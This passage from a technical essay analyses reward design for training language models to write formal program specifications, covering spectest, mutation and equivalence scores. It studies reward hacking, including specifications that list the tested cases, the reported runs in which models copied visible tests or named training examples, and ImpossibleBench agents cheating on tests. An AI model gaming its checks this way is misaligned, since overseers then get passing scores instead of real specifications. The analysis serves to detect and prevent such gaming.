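where $p_w$ and $s_w$ describe the weak specification. The next table keeps $p_w = 0.95$ and $s_w = 0.25$ and divides the same 0.80 differently.

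| Weight on verification | Weight on spectests | Break-even chance for the full-strength specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 77.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 59.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 50.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 32.7% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 23.8% |

If spectests carry no weight, the strong specification must verify as often as the weak one to earn the same expected reward. Putting more weight on spectests lowers the required verification rate, but never below 23.8%, because a specification must still pass the gate before its strength counts.

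The same reasoning applies to single clauses. Adding the condition that the result is an element raises the weak specification's score from 1/4 to 3/4. This increases the expected reward if the proof still succeeds at least 63% as often as before, since $0.425 / 0.675 \approx 0.63$. For the step from 3/4 to the exact specification, the success rate must stay at 84% or more of its previous level. A clause that catches none of the tests lowers the expected reward if it makes the proof any less likely to succeed. SpecRL thus discourages such clauses, much as a reference-based reward discourages risky clauses that go beyond the reference.

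These thresholds are approximate, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. They also don't account for a model getting better at proofs. Training may first push a model toward the weak specification and then, once it writes better invariants, toward the exact one, provided it still tries the exact one often enough for training to reinforce it.

### The findItem example

To isolate the effect of the spectests, Huang and colleagues trained a baseline with the same rewards for extraction, compilation and verification, but with Re:Form's all-or-nothing comparison with the reference instead of the spectest reward. They illustrate the difference with `findItem`, a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and returns a Boolean, `found`. The three postconditions are roughly as follows, where `Match(i)` means "position `i` exists and holds an item with that name".

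```
// reference
ensures found ==> exists i :: Match(i)

// baseline: the reference clause, plus
ensures Match(0) ==> found

// SpecRL
ensures found <==> exists i :: Match(i)
```

The reference specification requires that a matching item exist whenever the method returns true. It doesn't restrict when the method can return false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The baseline's specification also forbids returning false when the first item matches. SpecRL's specification requires the method to return true if any item matches and false otherwise.

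This method has eight spectests. Two change `found` to true when no item matches. The other six change it to false when an item matches. In three of those six, the match is the first item, and in the other three it comes later.

| Postcondition | Tests rejected | Strength reward in SpecRL | Strength reward in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2/8 | 0.125 | full |
| Written by the baseline | 5/8 | 0.3125 | full |
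| Written by SpecRL | 8/8 | 0.50 | full |

The baseline gives all three versions the same reward, so training would favour whichever verifies most often. In SpecRL, the complete version earns a higher average reward than the baseline's partial one as long as it verifies at least 77% as often. The baseline still went beyond its reference without being rewarded for it, which supports the view that such a reward does not limit a model to the reference.

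Huang and colleagues attribute the result to SpecRL continuing to explore as long as the reward keeps rising. The incentives do encourage this, but one chosen example cannot show how often it happens. A score of 8/8 also doesn't prove that a specification is general, because one that only listed the tested inputs could get the same score.

### Results on composed programs

Huang and colleagues trained four models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 4,396 programs. They tested the models on DafnyComp-Spec, which contains 232 held-out programs from DafnyComp, Re:Form's benchmark of chained functions. The next table gives the 7B model's results in per cent, averaged over eight outputs per program. The last column is completeness divided by the compilation rate.

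| 7B model | Compiles | Proof success | Completeness | At least as strong as reference | Completeness per compiling output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 67.03 | 5.44 | 18.15 | 2.93 | 27.1 |
| Re:Form-style baseline | 78.02 | 7.81 | 17.58 | 3.02 | 22.5 |
| SpecRL | 78.50 | 10.40 | 24.30 | 5.87 | 31.0 |

SpecRL nearly doubled the fine-tuned model's proof success and raised completeness by about a third. The abstract gives smaller relative gains, 49.96% for proof success and 26.46% for completeness, which match the paper's results for sets of eight outputs per program, not for single outputs.

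Completeness can exceed proof success, as it does in every row, because the evaluation, unlike SpecRL's training reward, doesn't require verification. An output that doesn't compile scores zero, but one that compiles and fails verification still gets credit for every wrong output its specification rejects. Even if SpecRL's verified outputs rejected every test, they would contribute only 10.40 points of its 24.30 completeness score. At least 13.9 points, more than half, therefore come from outputs that failed verification.

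Some of those specifications may be correct but lack a finished proof. Others may be false, and a false specification can easily reject wrong outputs. Measuring completeness only among verified outputs would better reflect what users get and would match what training rewarded.

Averaging over all outputs also mixes the strength of the specifications with the model's ability to write code that compiles. Reinforcement learning raised the compilation rate by about 10 to 17 points, which by itself can raise completeness. The last column partly corrects for this by giving completeness per compiling output, though the additional outputs that compile may belong to harder programs. At 0.5B, this measure fell from 27.8% to 24.8% with SpecRL, while completeness over all outputs rose from 16.73% to 18.99%. At 1.5B, 3B and 7B, completeness per compiling output rose.

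The Re:Form-style baseline shows something closer to a Goodhart effect. At 7B its proof success rose by 2.37 points while its completeness fell by 0.57 points, or 3.1% of the fine-tuned model's score. Its reward did not include spectests, so they are an independent measure here. The fall is small, and at the other three sizes the baseline's completeness rose slightly. But the compilation rate also rose at 7B. Outputs that don't compile count as zero in the completeness average, so additional compiling outputs cannot lower it, and the outputs that would have compiled anyway must have become weaker overall. Completeness per compiling output was lower than the fine-tuned model's at all four sizes.

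The spectests are not an independent check on SpecRL itself. The same pipeline wrote the training and evaluation tests using the same language models, so a kind of wrong output missing from one set is probably missing from the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may miss gaps that only highly structured inputs would reveal. They saved each model every ten training steps and chose the version with the highest average reward on separate validation programs. That reward relies on the same kind of test, so the choice favours whichever version best exploits any weakness the test sets share.

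The comparison with the references is a better check, since SpecRL did not train on it. At 7B, the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference doubled from 2.93% to 5.87%, while the baseline, which did train on that comparison, reached only 3.02%. SpecRL's improvement therefore extends beyond its own kind of test. The references also have gaps, as `findItem` shows, so the comparison provides little evidence about behaviour that neither the references nor the spectests cover.

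### Removing the verification gate

Huang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with one part of the reward removed at a time. The results for single outputs were as follows.

| 1.5B model | Proof success | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| SpecRL | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| SpecRL without spectests | 4.15% | 19.11% |
| SpecRL without verification | 1.56% | 29.42% |

The model trained without the verification reward and its gate had by far the highest completeness, but its proof success ended below the fine-tuned model's. It had learned to write specifications that reject many outputs but that Dafny rarely accepts.

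Every spectest contains a wrong output, so nothing penalises a specification for rejecting correct ones too. For `Max`, the clause `ensures m == 7` rejects 14, 100, 3 and 99. It scores 4/4, the same as the exact specification, although it is false for almost every array. `ensures false` would also score 4/4. Without the gate, either clause could earn the full 0.70 still available, and both are far easier to write than a correct description of the program.

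Huang and colleagues describe the ungated model's specifications more charitably, saying they may match the program's behaviour better but are rarely provable. Their scores don't show which description is right. The introductory guide to Dafny gives two main reasons why verification fails, which are that the specification disagrees with the code or that it is true but Dafny cannot find the proof. Either would produce high completeness with low proof success. The second is also plausible here, because training without a reward for verification does not encourage the model to write good invariants. Running the specifications on the program's real outputs would help to distinguish the two causes, since a true specification accepts all of them.

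The ungated model scored 29.42% for completeness, so it did not simply write `ensures false` everywhere. A model that did would have scored near 78%, because about 78% of the SpecRL model's outputs compiled and Huang and colleagues report similar rates for the variants.

Training without the gate also lowered proof success only very slightly, from the fine-tuned model's 1.72% to 1.56%. With 232 programs and eight outputs each, that is a drop from 32 verified outputs to 29, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison with full SpecRL is more informative. Training with the gate raised the number of verified outputs to 82, about two and a half times the fine-tuned model's total, while training without it added none and raised completeness by more than 11 points.

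Removing the verification reward reduced proof success much less for Yan and colleagues than for SpecRL, perhaps because their strength check ran inside the verifier. SpecRL's tests require only that the specification compiles.

### Whether stronger specifications help proofs

The break-even calculation assumes that a stronger specification makes a proof less likely to succeed. That holds for a method on its own, but in a program with several methods, a stronger specification can help a proof succeed. A weak specification can leave a caller's proof without a fact it needs, as with the caller of `Max` in the first section.

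*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found this effect in 110 Dafny programs. Weak postconditions consistently caused assertions in test methods to fail, even when Dafny had accepted the method itself.

Suppose a model can prove that a method meets a weak specification 95% of the time and a strong one 70% of the time. The proof of the code that calls the method succeeds 30% of the time with the weak specification and 80% with the strong one. If the two proofs are independent, the whole program verifies about 29% of the time with the weak specification and 56% with the strong one. In this example, even a reward based only on proof success favours the strong specification.

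Most of the training programs, however, need only one or two functions, so the model would rarely learn this from a proof reward. With a reward for strength, it could learn to write fuller specifications on those simpler programs, and the benefit for callers would then appear on DafnyComp-Spec. SpecRL verifies more programs than the Re:Form-style baseline at every model size, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the effect on callers.

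The 1.5B runs only weakly support this explanation. If stronger specifications help callers, SpecRL should clearly beat the version trained without spectests, but it had 82 verified outputs against 77, and at least one verified output for 17 programs against 16. The Re:Form-style baseline had only 57 verified outputs, so at this size most of SpecRL's lead over it in proof success would remain without the spectests. The all-or-nothing reward seems to have held the baseline back, as the subset reward did in Re:Form's own runs, where it lowered proof success at every size. Huang and colleagues ran this comparison only at 1.5B, and the benefit to callers could be greater in larger models, which write stronger specifications and can prove more of them.

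## Specifications that list the tested cases

A specification can reject every spectest and still leave almost every input unconstrained. This one for `Max` does so:

```
ensures a[..] == [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] ==> m == 5
ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
```

The first clause rejects the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3, and the second rejects 99 for the empty array. Both clauses are true of the code, so the verifier accepts them if the invariants are adequate. The specification then earns the full SpecRL reward of 1, the same as the exact specification, but it allows any output for the array [2, 7].

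SpecRL's verification gate cannot reject a specification that only lists true cases, because the program satisfies every entry. The safeguards against edited code and trivial clauses don't apply either.

The gate does make a list cost something. Dafny needs an invariant even for a claim about one array. The two general invariants that support the exact specification would serve. A model could also tabulate the loop's progress on that array:

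```
invariant a[..] == [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] ==> m == [3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5][i]
```

Listing the tested cases in the specification saves little proof work for `Max`. It could save more for a method whose general proof is difficult, and training would then favour the list.

### When training finds the shortcut

Whether the model can see the tests matters most. In SpecRL the prompt contains only the program, so a model would have to guess the tested inputs. It gets 160 attempts at each program, eight in each of 20 passes through the data. If one attempt in a thousand included a clause for a particular tested array, the chance that at least one of the 160 did would be about 15%. By default the pipeline uses five inputs with three wrong outputs each, so a correct guess rejects about a fifth of the wrong outputs and adds 0.10 to the reward of a verified answer. This partial credit would let a model build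 up a list of tested inputs one at a time.

A list learned this way does not help with another program. SpecRL's gains on programs outside its training set are therefore evidence that the model did not often list the tested cases, and Huang and colleagues report no instance of it.

If the prompt includes the tests, the model can learn to copy them into its specifications. This works on every new problem, so the model doesn't have to guess the tests or see the same problem repeatedly.

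The length of the list depends more on the number of tested inputs than on the number of tests. The clause `m == 5` rejects every wrong output for its array, so testing more wrong outputs for that array doesn't lengthen the list. A typical SpecRL test set needs about five clauses.

Having few tests does not by itself make a model increasingly exploit them, at least in ordinary code generation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either about three tests per task or about 105. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks. Some wrong programs passed the small test sets and were rewarded, but their share did not grow during training. Larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

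Finally, the incentive to list the tested cases is stronger when a general postcondition is hard to write. One problem in *AuXSpec* gives an array of 0s, 1s and 2s and asks for the number of subsequences made of one or more 0s, then one or more 1s, then one or more 2s. A general postcondition has to define such a subsequence and count the sets of positions that select one, while a list needs only three equations, which give the count as 3 for [0, 1, 2, 2], 0 for [2, 2, 0, 0] and 7 for [0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2].

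### A specification run that copied its tests

This failure occurred in at least one reported run that trained a model to write specifications. AuXSpec trains models to write specifications in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, from a problem description and a few test cases. Its full reward combines those tests with language-model judges. In one experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed the judges and gave the top reward to any specification that passed the tests. Training required no proofs, so listing the test cases did not even have the drawback it has in Dafny.

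The table shows the percentage of single outputs that passed. On AuXSpec-Test, a set of held-out problems, both judges and tests had to accept the specification. Verina is a separate benchmark of 189 problems that scores specifications on test cases.

| Training step | AuXSpec-Test | Verina, tests in the prompt | Verina, no tests in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.1 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| 75 | 26.3 | 63.0 | 55.3 |
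| 100 | 35.8 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| 125 | 31.6 | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| 150 | 20.0 | 88.4 | 52.0 |

By the last ten steps, the reward accepted 84.7% of the specifications the model wrote in training, but the model's score on AuXSpec-Test had fallen to 20.0%. AuXSpec attributes this gap to the model restating the given tests as the specification. The run had used only about a third of the training prompts by then, so the model learned to do this without long repetition of the same problems. A comparison run with the judges in place kept improving, from 34.9% after a similar number of prompts to 46.7% after about 6,200.

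A model can score higher with visible tests without copying them, because examples can clarify an ambiguous description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no part in this training, rose from 42.1% to 85.1% on Verina when the tests were visible. But using examples only for clarification would not explain the last row, where the score with tests rose while the score without them dropped by 12 points.

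The number of final specifications that were lists is less certain. AuXSpec classes 1.9% of specifications as tautological at step 50 and 58.8% at step 150. That class is meant for specifications that compute the answer instead of stating what makes it correct, so it may include restated algorithms as well as copied tests.

### Labels instead of rules

An experiment on logic puzzles isolates the effect of the checker more cleanly. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the trains and compares the results with the labels. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification.

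A model can satisfy this checker by listing `eastbound(train0)`, `eastbound(train1)` and so on, without finding a rule. Some answers disguised the list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has any of several individually named cars.

Helff and colleagues devised isomorphic perturbation testing to detect such answers. They recheck each answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name, while colours and other attributes stay the same. The red-car rule still works, but a list that names `train0` fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed copy.

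On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5-nano produced 184 shortcuts and properly solved 3%, so the usual checker would have passed about 77% of its answers. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort produced 59 shortcuts on the same puzzles. Over all 1,000 puzzles it produced more than 80, compared with 32 at medium effort and none at low effort. GPT-5 produced four, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none.

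Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The comparison between models supports this only weakly, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because OLMo-3, an open model with such training, produced no shortcuts. Its successor OLMo-3.1, which was trained for longer, produced 13 shortcuts.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that set the reward. With the usual checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward was based on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. Each setup was run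 only once, but the late split suggests that a short trial run can miss the problem. The decline in AuXSpec also began only after step 100.

Writing specifications resembles this task in that the researcher wants a general statement but the checker tests only particular cases. The honest answer is usually easier to find for specifications, though, because the model has a program or a description and doesn't have to infer the rule from examples alone.

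A specification that lists cases is harder to catch than a list of trains in the puzzles. Any train missing from the puzzle list counts as not eastbound, so the list misclassifies new eastbound trains. The two clauses for `Max` don't constrain the output for new arrays. They hold for the program on every input, so a verifier accepts them.

### Remedies and their costs for honest specifications

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a reward's checker before training, that is, probing it with many inputs to find wrong answers it accepts. For spectests, one such input is a specification that lists the tested cases. If it earns the full reward, the reward needs changing, though each possible change has a drawback.

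The crudest remedy is a limit on specification length. The list for `Max` has two clauses and the exact specification has three, so any limit that excludes the list also excludes the exact specification. A limit can work only when the tested inputs far outnumber the clauses an exact specification needs. Even then, it would penalise methods whose correct behaviour is a table, such as one that returns the number of days in a month.

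A reward could also penalise constants that occur in the tests. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, searches code for such matches but has a reviewer judge each one, because constants such as 0 are usually harmless. An automatic penalty would also penalise the exact specification of `Max`, which contains the -1 that the method returns for an empty array. Legitimate thresholds, such as the income at which a tax rate changes, are especially likely to be penalised because good tests check boundary values. A model could also evade the penalty by writing 5 as `2 + 3`. AuXSpec's full reward has a narrower rule that gives zero for special-casing or copying the tests. This rule applied to less than 0.2% of specification outputs.

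A model that cannot see the tests cannot list their cases in its specification. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance, but agents could still write special cases for the tested inputs.

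When a request is ambiguous, as in Lahiri's example of removing duplicates, a specification that follows one reasonable reading scores poorly if the hidden tests assume the other. Showing the model a few examples and scoring it on others would reduce this problem. It doesn't arise in SpecRL, because the program determines the behaviour.

Renaming works well in the train puzzles because the names carry no meaning, but program inputs often do. Reordering the array leaves the answer of `Max` unchanged, so a specification should still reject 100 for [5, 1, 3, 1, 4], which the list of tested cases fails to do. But if the scorer kept the old answer, reordering would penalize a correct specification of a method that returns the position of the largest element. Replacing the characters in a grid would penalize any correct specification of `findPrincess`, since the method looks for the letter `p`.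 Helff and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving colours unchanged, but in a program somebody has to decide which values must stay the same.

When the program is available, a scorer can run it on any changed input to get the right output. It can also draw new inputs for each training step, which makes a memorised list nearly worthless. The scorer should use the same new tests for every answer in a group, or the answers' relative rewards would depend partly on luck. Huang and colleagues paid about $250 in model fees for their fixed tests. Renewing them for each of 20 passes would cost roughly $5,000 at the same rate, though simple random inputs would be cheaper.

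Random inputs, however, would give low scores to specifications with a justified precondition, because a specification rejects nothing on inputs that its precondition excludes. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted array, and a random ordering of ten different numbers is sorted about once in 3.6 million draws. A specification that correctly requires sorted input would therefore score close to zero. Drawing only sorted arrays solves this, provided the sorting condition comes from somewhere other than the specification under test. Otherwise a model could choose its own test inputs by writing a precondition that admits only those.

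## Mutation scores and specifications that fix incidental behaviour

A mutation score measures how much a specification rules out. To compute it, one introduces errors into the program or its output and counts how many the specification exposes.

The shared-elements method from the first section, whose specification allows missing elements, illustrates both kinds of mutation. Lahiri changed the output for one pair of arrays from the expected [4, 5] to [4], and the specification accepts both. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) altered the program in a similar example by removing the `if` block that adds elements to the result. The method then always returned an empty list, and Dafny still accepted it.

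### The two formulas

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, define a score of the first kind for FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java programs. Models annotate the programs in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which has preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants much like Dafny's. A tool called Major then makes small changes to each program $P$, such as replacing one operator with another, which gives a set of mutants $M(P)$. The completeness rate of a specification $S$ is

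$$\mathrm{CR}(S, P) = \frac{|\{P' \in M(P) : V(S, P') \neq \mathrm{ok}\}|}{|M(P)|}$$

where $V(S, P')$ is the verifier's result for the mutant $P'$.

Lahiri's score needs no program, only a set $T$ of inputs with expected outputs. For each pair $(x, y)$ in $T$, a script makes up to five altered outputs $y' \neq y$. It flips Booleans, adds or subtracts a random number from 1 to 10, changes or appends a character, or drops or inserts an array element. If $T_1$ is the set of all altered pairs and $T_2$ the subset for which Dafny fails to prove that the specification allows the pair, the score is

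$$\frac{|T_2|}{|T_1|}$$

### Agreement with human judgement

Le-Cong and colleagues compared the completeness rate with human labels on 20 specifications. The rate averaged 0.91 for the eight that annotators labelled complete and 0.77 for the twelve they labelled incomplete. The annotators also picked the more complete specification in 66 pairs of incomplete ones, and Le-Cong and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Twelve specifications form exactly 66 pairs, so these judgements overlap heavily and carry less information than 66 independent ones would.

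In Lahiri's set of 64 labelled Dafny specifications, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it, with a few exceptions. At least three of the exceptions were mislabelled. For example, a specification for the largest difference between two list elements was labelled strong but required only an upper bound on that difference.

Only *Spec-Harness* compares the two kinds of score directly. Two doctoral students rated 100 verified JML specifications for completeness, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the framework's own output-mutation score. The completeness rate could be computed for only 55 of the specifications. On those 55, its correlation with the ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the output-mutation score.

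All of this evidence comes from specifications that nobody had optimised for the mutation score. It supports using the score to compare models, but gives little indication of what would happen if models were trained to raise it.

### Failed proofs that count as catches

*Spec-Harness* criticises the completeness rate using the example of `changeCase`, a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification for it with two faults. The precondition excludes valid characters such as `+`, and the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so turning `a` into `Q` would satisfy it. Major produced 33 mutants, and the scores were as follows.

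| Specification of `changeCase` | Mutants caught | Completeness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 0.09 |
| Model's version | 12 | 0.36 |
| Model's version without the precondition | 13 | 0.39 |
| Exact | 31 | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but the empty specification should have scored 0. It scored 0.09 because the verifier, OpenJML, could not prove a range check in some of the mutated code. Removing the precondition was a real repair, but it did not itself raise the score, because the one additional mutant caught was due to the same failure. The exact specification scores below 1 because two mutants behave exactly like the original program.

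The cause is the condition $V(S, P') \neq \mathrm{ok}$, which counts a timeout or an unrelated error the same as a proof that the mutant breaks the specification. Of the catches on the 55 rated specifications, only 27% came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant, while 32% were timeouts and 40% were other verification failures in the mutated code.

Loop invariants can also earn credit. The next table shows four small changes to `Max` and assumes that the scorer keeps the model's invariants when it verifies a mutant. Every column except the first includes the invariants from the first section, and "tested cases" is the two-clause list from the previous section.

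| Change to `Max` | Empty, no invariants | Empty | Weak | Tested cases | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `m := a[0]` becomes `m := a[1]` | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| `return -1` becomes `return 1` | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
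| Score | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Dafny rejects the first mutant under any specification, because an array of length 1 has no element `a[1]`. The second mutant computes the minimum, which breaks an invariant, so an empty postcondition with good invariants scores as well as the weak specification. The list of tested cases scores as well as the exact specification, because an incorrect mutant is usually wrong on at least one of the listed inputs.

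The fourth change has no effect on the result, so no true postcondition can catch it. A model could gain the last quarter of the mutation score only with annotations that Dafny can prove for the original code but not for a harmless variant of it. A postcondition that verifies just inside the time limit might do this, since a slightly different program could push the proof past the limit. When several answers to a prompt already catch every mutant that an honest specification can, training can reinforce only these accidental differences between them.

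Like SpecRL's spectests, this score needs a verification gate, because a specification that the verifier cannot prove for any program would fail on every mutant and score 1. FormalBench avoids this by computing the rate only for specifications that verify on the original program, but its averages then depend on which specifications pass. CodeLlama-34B reached 100% completeness with a success rate of 0.1%, or about one program in 700. With example annotations in the prompt, its success rate rose to 5.3% and its completeness fell to 60.3%.

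### A search that may return any match

Mutation can also penalise a specification for leaving the program freedom that the user intended. Suppose a user wants a method that returns any position where a key occurs in an array, or -1 if the key is absent. The simplest code scans from the left and so returns the first match.

```
method Find(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures i == -1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != key
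  ensures i != -1 ==> 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == key
{
  for j := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < j ==> a[k] != key
  {
    if a[j] == key { return j; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The two `ensures` clauses state what the user asked for. A stricter specification adds a third, which requires the first match:

```
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key
```

For the array [4, 7, 7, 7, 2] and the key 7, the code returns 1. *Spec-Harness* alters an integer by adding or subtracting 1 or 2, or by replacing it with 0, which here gives four different outputs (-1, 0, 2 and 3).

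| Altered output | Acceptable to the user? | Faithful specification | With the third clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 0 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | yes | allows | rejects |
| 3 | yes | allows | rejects |
| Score | | 2/4 | 4/4 |

The faithful specification loses half its score because it allows two correct answers. The third clause overspecifies by requiring a detail of this implementation that the task does not specify.

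Proving the third clause also takes no extra work here, because the loop invariant needed for the -1 case already implies it. With SpecRL's weights, a verified answer would earn 0.75 with the faithful specification and 1 with the stricter one. If only one tested array in five contained duplicates, the rewards would be 0.95 and 1. GRPO would enlarge even this small gap in a group whose answers were otherwise equal.

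Huang and colleagues justify their altered outputs on the grounds that the target methods are deterministic, so the code could never produce them. But `Find` is also deterministic, and position 2 is still a correct answer. The shared-elements method raises the same issue, since Lahiri notes that [5, 4] is as acceptable as [4, 5]. Lahiri's script happens to avoid the problem here because it drops or inserts elements but does not reorder them.

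Altering the program can produce the same unfairness. Suppose the search stored its match and left the loop with `break`. Replacing `break` with `continue`, one of the changes that Amaral and colleagues consider, would make it return the last match. This mutant still satisfies the faithful postcondition, so the postcondition cannot catch it. The original invariants might fail on the mutant, and it would then count as caught whatever the postcondition required.

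The third clause causes trouble when somebody changes the code. Suppose recent entries sit at the end of the array and a programmer reverses the search to run from right to left to save time. The new version still does what the user asked, and Dafny would accept it under the faithful specification if the invariant were changed to match. Dafny rejects it under the stricter specification, and the programmer has to find out whether "first" was a requirement or an accident. Deleting the clause may not be enough, because the proofs of calling methods may rely on it, which the faithful specification would have prevented.

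### When the strongest description is wanted

Some users do want every detail of the code's behaviour specified. Someone translating an old system into another language may need to preserve which match the search returns, because other programs depend on it. The third clause then specifies behaviour that the new version must reproduce.

Le-Cong and colleagues explicitly adopt this standard. They define a specification as complete if it states all the functional properties the program has, and they use the task to test how well models understand code. By that standard, a model that omits "first" has missed a property of the program and should score lower.

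A mutation score is a suitable measure of a specification when the code defines the correct behaviour, but when the user's request defines it, the score rewards the model for copying incidental behaviour from the code into the contract. The program alone doesn't show which case applies. Amaral and colleagues leave that decision to people. They ran their tool on 794 Dafny programs, inspected 284 of the mutants that Dafny had accepted, and found five specifications that needed strengthening. A training reward would have treated every mutant that Dafny accepted as a fault in the specification.

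### Mutation scores as targets

No published training run appears to have used a program-mutation score as the reward for writing specifications. The score's definition implies pressure toward fragile proofs and credit from invariants, but nobody has measured this pressure.

The most similar training runs reward tests instead of specifications. *MIST-RL* (2026) trains a model to write test suites that expose mutants and checks each new test only against mutants that earlier tests missed. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) rewards a coding agent for tests that catch altered versions of its own patch. A test catches a mutant by running it, so these rewards give no credit for failed proofs, and their results provide little evidence about the risk for specifications.

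*AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) uses a mutation score to choose among models. It tries each model on three sample programs for each type of control flow and ranks the models by success rate, completeness, verifier calls and running time. This ranking could favour a model whose proofs happen to be fragile, but it doesn't train any model to write such proofs.

More is known about output mutation, from both SpecRL's training runs and *Spec-Harness*. *Spec-Harness* gave three coding agents its scores while they worked and asked them to reach 0.75 both for accepting correct outputs and for rejecting altered ones. The next table gives the results on 120 Java tasks, scored on inputs the agents had not seen.

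| Agent | Verified: without scores | With scores | Verified and at least 0.75 on both: without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| Codex | 88% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| VeriAct | 90% | 88% | 57% | 63% |

The improvement carried over to new inputs, so the agents had not simply fitted the ones they were scored on, although the gain for VeriAct was not statistically significant. But overspecification would not show up in these figures, because the new tests also counted any output that differed from the program's as wrong. A clause like "first match" would therefore have raised the score on both sets.

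The same gap affects the evaluations of SpecRL and Re:Form. Both papers report a comparison with a reference, and an overspecified answer can do well in that comparison and on SpecRL's spectests. If either training method made overspecification more common, its published scores would have stayed level or risen.

### Remedies

The simplest way to handle failed proofs is to require a proof of rejection. *Spec-Harness* replaces the method body with fixed inputs and outputs, then uses OpenJML to attempt two proofs, one that the specification allows this input-output pair and one that it does not. An altered output counts as rejected only if the second proof succeeds. Replacing the body also removes the loop, so loop invariants don't raise the score.

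If neither proof succeeds, Spec-Harness leaves the pair out of the calculation. This is fair for evaluation, but a model could exploit it in training. A specification that provably rejects three of five altered outputs scores 3/3 if the other two are undecided, but 3/5 if it provably allows them. A reward should therefore count undecided pairs as not rejected.

Removing equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, raises the score a legitimate specification can reach. Le-Cong and colleagues filtered them with an existing tool and found only three equivalent mutants among the 232 that remained for 20 programs. Filtering reduces the reward for fragile proofs, but it doesn't solve the problem with `Find`. A version that returns the last match behaves differently from the original, so the filter keeps it, even though the user would accept either version.

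Detecting overspecification requires labels based on intent. In the example above, a person could mark positions 2 and 3 as acceptable. If the scorer then drops those two outputs, the faithful and the stricter specifications tie because both reject the remaining two. If it instead requires specifications to accept them, the stricter one scores lower. Labelling by hand works for a fixed set of outputs, but labelling new ones automatically requires a program that can recognise every acceptable answer. Such a program is itself a specification of the task, so anyone who has one could compare the model's specification with it directly.

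*AuXSpec* avoids this issue by selecting its training problems. The problems it adds from programming-contest sites must have a single accepted answer, because one reference output cannot label a problem that has several. It rejected 184 of 4,314 Codeforces problems (about 4%) for this reason. In a later evaluation on problems from international programming contests, it excluded a much larger share, 28 of 118 (24%).

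For its LeetCode problems, AuXSpec also excludes reorderings of the correct output from the wrong answers it tests against. This protects tasks that allow any order but removes a useful test when order matters. In a sorting task, for example, the obvious wrong answer is the same numbers out of order. Without that test, a specification that omits the requirement for sorted output can pass, though AuXSpec's judges might still detect the omission.

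Excluding problems with several correct answers keeps faithful specifications from being scored lower, but it also gives the model little practice at leaving a choice open. A model trained only on tasks with one right answer could learn to specify a single output for every task, including requests like the search above. AuXSpec's evaluation on contest problems omits the cases that would show whether this happens.

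## Equivalence scores and specifications that restate the program

Tests and mutants check a specification against only a sample of the wrong outputs it should reject. An equivalence score instead requires a proof that the specification rejects every output except the right one, so the score depends on which output counts as right. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) treats the code's own output as right, so it can score a specification without a reference. The benchmark, first posted in October 2025, has 2,389 programming problems in Dafny, most of them converted from the practice site LeetCode.

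### Proving that only one output is possible

A program $P$ and its specification earn the score if Dafny can prove two statements:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, P(x))$$

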